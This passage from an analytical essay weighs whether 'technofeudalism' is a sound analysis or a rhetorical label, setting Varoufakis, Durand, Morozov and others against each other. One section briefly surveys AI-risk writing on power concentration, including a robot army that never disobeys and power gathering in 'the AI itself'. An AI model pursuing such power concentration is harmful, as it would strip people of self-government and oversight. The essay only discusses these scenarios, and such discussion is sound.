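If each input earns what it adds to output, the index is (β + δ) / (α + β + γ + δ). If human labour has an exponent of 0.4 and the other three inputs have 0.2 each, AGI receives 40 per cent of income, even if the number of AGI workers doubles. Stiefenhofer says the model shows power shifting gradually to AGI, but this happens only if the exponents change. The index also doesn't separate rent from profit, so it cannot test Varoufakis's claim, and most people would call an economy in which the owners of capital have the power capitalism. The paper does not cite Varoufakis.

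In *Superhighway to serfdom*, published in Internet Policy Review, Mamer and Freyberg-Inan (2026) cite Varoufakis and argue that the metaverse would move the economy from digital capitalism to technofeudalism. Unlike Doctorow and Varoufakis, they see interoperability as part of the danger, because it could let leading companies turn their separate markets into environments that people live and work in.

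Forums and papers on AI risk sometimes borrow feudal images to discuss subjects other than rent. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* describes an imagined future in which people owe their rank to an uncle who once worked at OpenAI, as medieval families owed theirs to an ancestor who fought in a famous battle. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario headed "Corporate feudalism intensifies", in which employees of robotics companies become more loyal to their employers than to their countries because the companies can protect them.

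AI governance writers usually use the phrase "power concentration" rather than "technofeudalism". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that one country, company or person could end up with almost all global power, for instance by commanding a robot army that never disobeys. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) both have sections under that heading, though the latter cautions that concentration alone does not amount to catastrophe. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) raises the concern that power may concentrate in the hands of a few organisations or of the AI itself.

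Writers closer to law and politics tend to prefer "oligarchy" or a related term. *Artificial Power*, a report from the AI Now Institute, a think tank critical of the industry, uses the term "tech oligarchy" and discusses corporate consolidation. The legal scholar Julie Cohen chose the title *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia*, and Atal, Taggart and colleagues (2025) chose *Oligarchic sovereignty*. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) has a section on "digital robber barons". Varoufakis himself used "Broligarchs" in the title of a January 2025 article for Le Monde, according to his website.

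Some of these works describe something very like a fief without using the word. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a future in which taking part in society requires AI systems controlled by a handful of corporations. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications*, argues that a company practises "private governance" when people depend on its service, can't easily replace it and have no means of appeal. All three conditions would apply to a kettle maker suspended from Amazon.

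But AI risk writers also have a good reason to avoid the word. A lord needs serfs, and the platforms Varoufakis describes need users who post, review and click. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide to research on the problem, warns that AI progressively removes the need for humans. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* similarly argues that societies will have less incentive to care about people whose labour they can replace. A serf could at least threaten to stop working. If these writers are right, most people would end up with less bargaining power than serfs had, and "feudalism" would be too mild a word.

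### How common is the word?

Examples like these show that the word has spread, but not how quickly its use has grown. Morozov's *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* gives one figure, 300,000 views for Varoufakis's video with Žižek, but that figure predates Varoufakis's book, and some people presumably watched because of Žižek.

Google Trends could show when people became curious about the word. It rates search interest from 0 to 100, where 100 is the busiest moment in the chosen period, so even a rare word can reach 100. A jump in February 2024 would suggest that the book prompted the searches, and one in January 2025 would suggest that the inauguration did. Neither would show whether the people searching agreed with the theory or only wanted to know what the word meant.

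Counts of articles depend heavily on the spelling one searches for. Six of the texts discussed above show the problem:

| Text | Contains "technofeudalism" without a hyphen? | Uses Varoufakis's theory? |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorow's review | Yes | Yes |
| Stiefenhofer | No, "techno-feudalism" | No |
| Marriott | No, "digital serfs" | No |
| Littlejohn | No, "techno-feudalism" | No |
| Hightower | Yes, as a book title | No |
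| Mamer and Freyberg-Inan | Yes | Partly |

A search for the unhyphenated word finds three of the six. Including the hyphenated spelling adds two more, neither of which uses the theory. Including "neo-feudal" would add papers such as *The Great Compression* (2026), on AI and the world order, but also a lot of writing unrelated to technology.

Book titles also inflate the count. The American Affairs essay reviews three books with "technofeudalism" or a variant in the title, so it would count as a use whatever the reviewer thought of the word. Durand has since published *Beyond Techno-Feudalism*, which Williams (2026), in *Book review*, attributes to "Durant", so a search for "Durand" would miss that review. The count also includes critics such as the Swedish writer Efvergren (2026), who uses the word in *Ekonomin bakom technofeudalismen* to argue that the system is still largely the old capitalism.

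News counts also include the same article more than once. OtherWords lets anyone republish its columns, and National Memo ran Hightower's on the day it came out, under the title *As Big Tech Imposes A New Feudalism On America, Let's Fight Back* (2026). A database would probably record the two versions as separate articles with different headlines. Varoufakis's Marxist defence of his theory also appeared in both Jacobin and ZNetwork. ZNetwork also published *Techno-Feudalism in Africa* (Oppong and Nuamah, 2026), a new article that applies the word to another continent and is much better evidence of its spread than a second copy of an old one.

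Scholarly databases often search papers' reference lists as well as their text. *From Distorted Mirrors to Sovereign Reflections* (2026), a paper on people's digital selves, lists the book in its references, and *One Person, One Bot* (2025) cites Varoufakis for the general point that AI could make the powerful more powerful. A citation is at least good evidence that an author knows of the book.

A random sample of articles from each year, with duplicates removed, would measure the word's spread better than a dictionary entry would. Readers would record separately whether each writer uses the word, accepts the theory and names the book. A dictionary entry would show that editors had found steady use by many writers, and its definition would show which meaning they found most often. But dictionaries usually add words years after people start using them, so the date of an entry is a poor guide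 to when a word spread.

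## Is technofeudalism an analysis or a rhetorical label?

Evgeny Morozov attacked the idea in a 2022 essay, more than a year before Varoufakis's book came out. He put the fashion for "feudal-speak" down to the intellectual weakness of left-wing writers, who he thought could not explain how technology companies make money and so accused them of corrupting capitalism. He returned to the subject in Le Monde diplomatique in August 2025, with Cédric Durand as a main target. Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon planned to spend $320 billion on AI infrastructure that year, he argued, which landlords living off their rents would not normally do. The companies were also fighting price wars over AI services, and much of their income came from selling digital machinery to other companies, as Siemens sells industrial equipment.

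Durand (2025), in *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?*, replied that Morozov should have looked at the whole economy rather than at companies. Net private investment (new buildings and equipment, minus wear and tear) collapsed in the euro area, Britain and the United States after 2008 and has not recovered, even though the technology companies were investing heavily. Productivity growth has also slowed. Durand thinks other businesses pay a "digital tribute" that lowers the profits they can expect, so they invest less. He also doesn't accept that heavy spending makes someone a capitalist, because feudal lords competed with each other by spending on castles, wars and feasts.

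The castle is only a partial answer. It helped a lord hold his land but did nothing for the harvest, whereas a data centre strengthens Amazon and also runs its customers' payrolls. Durand also says little about the price wars. Varoufakis returns to the platforms' contests, which he sees as rivalry between fiefs, in his August 2026 defence of the theory. He compares them to medieval lords poaching each other's peasants by offering better terms. But he also says that competition over terms and conditions is what makes a labour market a market, so by his own definition those lords were competing in a labour market.

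### A server bill, described twice

Suppose a company that sells dental-records software pays Amazon $10,000 a month to rent servers that cost Amazon $7,000 to provide. In Morozov's description, Amazon buys machines and electricity and sells the use of them. The software company needs servers to make its product, as a factory needs motors, and the remaining $3,000 is Amazon's profit. If Google offers the same service for $8,000, Amazon must cut its price or lose the customer.

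Durand would begin with the customer's dependence. The company has stored its data with Amazon and written its software around Amazon's tools. If moving would cost $60,000 and Google's offer saves $2,000 a month, the move would take 30 months to pay for itself. A company that can't plan that far ahead will stay, so Amazon can go on charging $10,000.

Each description applies to part of the bill. Amazon could earn $1,000 a month even if it had to match Google's price. It earns the other $2,000 because leaving is expensive, which makes that amount rent in Varoufakis's sense. If moving cost only $6,000, the company would recover the money in three months, and Amazon would probably have to give up most of the rent. But a factory whose engineers know only Siemens controllers would also find it expensive to switch, and people don't usually call Siemens a feudal lord.

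Varoufakis mostly agrees with Morozov here, saying that Amazon is an ordinary supplier of commodities when it rents out server space. This is a large concession, because the server business brings in more than half of Amazon's operating profit. He partly retracts it in a footnote, arguing that Uber, Airbnb and Meta rent the servers to run cloud capital of their own, which makes the rental a joint venture between cloudalists. But Netflix also rents servers from Amazon, and Varoufakis classes a Netflix subscription as an ordinary commodity. The same server would then count as capitalist or technofeudal depending on whether Netflix or Uber rented it. His reasoning would also make any supplier a partner in its customer's business.

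Morozov and Varoufakis disagree more sharply about Google. Morozov treats search results as a commodity that takes enormous investment to produce. Varoufakis replies that nobody buys them, so they cannot be commodities. The American Affairs review follows Morozov in pointing out that Google sells advertisers access to its users' screens. It also repeats his view that Spotify is as capitalist as Henry Ford, and that the rentiers in the music business are the record labels. The historian Andrea Komlosy (2026), in *Rezension*, similarly calls the book a strong diagnosis with the wrong name, because data centres and profits lie behind the cloud.

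### Investment and productivity after 2024

Durand's figures end in 2024, just as AI spending was starting to rise sharply. The four companies spent about $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and early in 2026 they planned to spend roughly $650 billion that year. Morozov's account has held up well as a description of how the companies behave.

The figures for whole economies are less clear. Investment in computers and software accounted for most of the growth in American output in the first half of 2025, before subtracting imported chips, while many other kinds of business investment were weak. Durand could say that this fits his account, in which platforms invest heavily and other businesses invest little. But high interest rates and new tariffs also discourage businesses from building factories, so he would need to show that those paying the most to platforms cut their investment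 the most. He admits that inequality, finance and government policy matter too, and that he is summarising.

American productivity is a bigger problem for Durand's argument. Output per hour in American businesses grew by 2 per cent or more in both 2024 and 2025, compared with about 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019. It also grew quickly from 1995 to 2004, so the continuous decline that Durand sees since the mid-1990s did not happen in the United States, which has the biggest platforms. The digital tribute has evidently not prevented the recent improvement, though AI may have had little to do with that improvement.

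Productivity growth in the euro area and Britain stayed weak. Durand writes of a new colonisation of countries that lack their own digital industries, and he could argue that Europeans are paying tribute to Americans. I think this is the best use he could make of the figures, though Europe's loss of cheap Russian gas in 2022 may also have contributed to the weak growth. But "feudalism" would be a strange name for a flow of money between continents. *Beyond techno-feudalism* (Smyrnaios, 2026) proposes "digital imperialism", which fits better.

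Investment collapsed in 2008, when cloud computing was still a tiny business, so platforms may have delayed the recovery but did not cause the slump. Weak growth is also poor evidence that capitalism has ended, since capitalist economies had a terrible decade for investment in the 1930s.

### What would make a fee feudal?

Durand takes his definition of feudalism from Guy Bois, a historian of medieval Normandy. Bois describes an economy in which small producers work largely on their own, and lords use political or other extra-economic force to take a levy from them. Durand concedes that small-scale production does not fit the modern economy at all, so his comparison rests on the levy. Modern production depends on the combined knowledge of whole societies, and he thinks AI increases that dependence.

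Medieval lords needed force to extract payment because peasants could feed their families without them. A kettle maker that sells on Amazon pays because it needs customers. It signed a contract and can close its account, and if it refuses to pay, it loses access to the site. Most Marxists would call this economic pressure and regard it as typical of capitalism, in which workers can leave any particular employer but must then find another.

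In his 2023 review of the book for Jacobin, Henry Snow similarly argued that users can leave platforms and often do. Varoufakis answers that Marxists have never been impressed by formal freedom, since wage workers are formally free too. That is a fair reply to the claim that users are free, but Marx was describing capitalism, so the comparison with wage workers supports Snow's view that we still live under it.

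Jodi Dean makes a better case that today's economy involves coercion. Replying to Morozov in New Left Review in 2022, she pointed out that a lord took the peasants' produce and sat in judgement over them. She argues that companies now write private law through terms of service, confidentiality agreements and compulsory arbitration, which keeps disputes out of the public courts. She adds that many Uber drivers borrow money to buy a car and then can't afford to stop driving.

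But arbitration clauses work because public courts enforce them, and courts can also overrule a platform. Dean cites the British ruling of February 2021 that rejected Uber's description of its drivers as independent contractors. An English serf generally could not go to the king's court to dispute what he owed his lord. Debt and dependence also existed under capitalism. American Affairs describes the company towns of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, where capitalist employers paid workers in overpriced tokens and so recovered part of the wages.

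The same review gives an example that fits Bois better, though for another purpose. Farmers cannot repair their own John Deere tractors because copyright law protects the software locks. Here the state's power does secure a company's income. But patents have done the same for manufacturers for centuries, and Varoufakis treats income from patents as a normal part of capitalism.

I think most platform fees fail Bois's test. Durand's material on government is stronger. He describes executives from Meta, Palantir and OpenAI who joined a US military body while keeping their jobs, and Palantir's growing hold on government data. He also says that Amazon, Walmart, Facebook and X are planning their own currencies. *How Big Tech Became Part of the State* (Morozov and Durand, 2025) is a debate on the subject. According to its introduction, some people find the situation feudal because technology owners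 were using political influence to shape regulations instead of outcompeting their rivals. American railway companies also did that in the nineteenth century. A company that could force people to use its money would differ from those railways, either as something new or as a return to something older.

### The medievalists' objection

Many historians of the Middle Ages prefer not to use the word "feudalism" even for that period. Elizabeth A. R. Brown argued in a 1974 article, "The Tyranny of a Construct", that the term imposed a false uniformity on very different societies, and that teachers kept using it mainly because it was convenient. Twenty years later, Susan Reynolds reviewed the evidence in *Fiefs and Vassals* and concluded that historians had taken ideas about fiefs and vassals from later lawyers and read them back into earlier centuries. American Affairs emphasises another of her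 findings, that bonds between people of similar rank mattered more than the familiar pyramid of king, lords and vassals suggests.

Reynolds's critique weakens Varoufakis's argument more than Durand's. Varoufakis describes Amazon as an overlord granting fiefs to "vassal capitalists", an image taken directly from the feudal pyramid. Durand relies on the relationship between lords and peasants, which Reynolds was not writing about. Durand can also reply that historians argue about "capitalism" and still use the word. A disputed word can still be useful if the writer defines it and uses it consistently.

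David Addison and Merle Eisenberg, two historians of the early Middle Ages, argue in Jacobin that the new theories of feudalism bring "more confusion than clarity". They add that the theorists draw on "divergent medieval pasts", so two writers may agree that feudalism is returning but mean different things by it.

The American Affairs review argues that Varoufakis hardly defines feudalism. It reduces his theory to the formula "rent > profit" and questions whether this is new. Supermarkets have had similar power over their suppliers for decades, since they decide which products to stock, where to put them and how much of the price the farmer keeps. French farmers were protesting against this power in the 1960s.

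Varoufakis answers that everyone in a supermarket sees the same shelves and prices, whereas Amazon and Instacart can show each shopper something different. This difference is real and may well matter more than the size of the fee, but it isn't medieval, because no lord could watch each peasant all day and adjust his demands by the minute.

The review also objects to the word "rent". It argues that platform owners built their platforms, unlike landlords, who did not make the land, so their unusually high income should be called "superprofit". Varoufakis models cloud rent on what Marx called absolute rent, a payment simply for permission to use land. But if Big Tech's wealth comes from investment in machines, as he now says, at least part of what Amazon charges is a return on that investment, and he offers no way to work out how much.

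### Does the word excuse capitalism?

Some of the fiercest critics are Marxists who worry about the word's effect on left-wing politics. The French economist and philosopher Frédéric Lordon fears that it directs people's anger at one version of capitalism when they ought to break with capitalism itself. He also complains that Mélenchon's movement talks about "the people" where it used to talk about workers. Delamangue develops this second complaint. He thinks workers have a unique power to overthrow capitalism because their labour is central to it, and that a theory of networks and tribute hides this. He also worries that such theories lead to proposals for national unity, which would presumably put workers on the same side as most of their employers.

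The geographer Geoff Mann objects that if capitalism is already dead, nobody can blame it for today's misery. He calls this "a gift to the capitalist". Another geographer, Matt Huber, thinks that attacking rentiers for making money without working makes ordinary capitalists look as if they had earned theirs.

The word's spread on the right gives these critics some support, since both Bannon and Kotkin use feudal language to defend a healthier capitalism. But the theory doesn't necessarily lead to that position. Varoufakis wants society to own both cloud capital and ordinary capital. Durand accepted in 2022 that if Morozov was right about the digital economy, his own critique would be as useless as Don Quixote's attack on the windmill. He still thought the idea worth exploring, because if it failed, the older case against capitalism would survive.

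In August 2026 Varoufakis replied that his critics had mistaken the kind of argument he was making. Marx studied capitalism in its purest form and asked where the accumulation of capital would lead, rather than condemning it for being corrupt or unfair. Varoufakis says he is doing the same. On his account, cloud capital grew out of capitalism's own logic, so returning to a purer capitalism could not have prevented it and cannot reverse it now.

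He supports this with a model that divides the economy in two. Workers in the productive part make goods and earn their employers a profit rate, π. The "technofeudal" part makes nothing and collects cloud rent at a rate ρ, which is total cloud rent divided by what the owners spend on machines and wages. Each rate has a threshold, marked with a star:

dπ/dt = α(ρ − ρ*)

dρ/dt = β(π* − π)

The positive numbers α and β set the speed of change. In the upper equation, profits rise when the cloud rent rate is above its threshold, because owners are converting productive capital into cloud capital, which leaves less productive capital. In the lower equation, cloud rents fall when profits are above their threshold, because by then there is too much cloud capital.

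Suppose the thresholds are 10 per cent for profit and 20 per cent for cloud rent, and the economy starts with profit at 10 and cloud rent at 25. Profit rises above 10, which pushes cloud rent down. Once cloud rent drops below 20, profit starts falling, and when profit is below 10, cloud rent begins to recover. If the thresholds stay fixed, the equations repeat this cycle for ever. The collapse Varoufakis forecasts depends on a separate argument that both thresholds fall as cloud capital accumulates.

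The published model is inconsistent with its description. In the sentence introducing the upper equation, profits *fall* when cloud rent passes its threshold, but in the equation they rise. Reversing the sign to match the text removes the cycle, and the economy then generally moves away from the balance point, with one rate rising as the other falls.

Even if Varoufakis's model is wrong, it is more than a slogan, because he has clearly tried to explain how his system works. But the model is hard to test. He gives no values for α or β and says the analysis cannot predict the timing of the cycles. The two rates are also hard to measure, because rent and profit look the same in company accounts. When Snow pointed out that Alexa had lost Amazon billions, Varoufakis called the loss an accounting mirage, because Alexa helps Amazon collect rents elsewhere. He may be right, but if a loss can be a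 hidden rent, it is hard to see how any company's accounts could be evidence against him.

Varoufakis concludes that whether this amounts to a break with capitalism is "a matter of judgement, not calculation". He considers both names defensible and describes the present system as both capitalist and technofeudal, though his book had said that capitalism was dead. He says the purpose of a new term is "to jolt our collective imagination". By his own later account, then, the theory of cloud capital provides the analysis and the name is largely for effect.

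### What the theory would have to predict

Ordinary monopoly capitalism would also produce high fees, trapped customers and enormous fortunes, so these can't show that an economy is technofeudal. Supporters of the idea need to predict something that monopoly capitalism wouldn't produce.

Cloud services will soon provide a partial test. From January 2027, the European Union's Data Act will stop most cloud providers from charging customers for switching to a rival. If switching becomes easy and prices fall towards costs, the server business will look like Morozov's Siemens. If prices don't fall even though switching is easy, Durand's talk of tribute will be more convincing, although collusion between providers could also keep prices up.

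Durand's account of stagnation implies that industries with high platform fees should invest less than similar industries with low ones, and that their investment should start to catch up when a regulator caps the fees. Testing these predictions would show whether the tribute does the damage he claims, but not that it is feudal, since an ordinary monopolist's high prices could have the same effect.

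To justify the medieval name, the theory would have to predict that companies will collect money through political power of their own. They might make people use a company currency, defy court rulings without consequences, or charge people who never agreed to deal with them. Durand comes close when he warns that company currencies could displace national ones and leave central banks unable to control their financial systems. To make this a prediction, he would have to say what share of payments he expects company currencies to take, and by when.

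Varoufakis's prediction that the AI subscription business will collapse needs a date as well, because most businesses collapse eventually.
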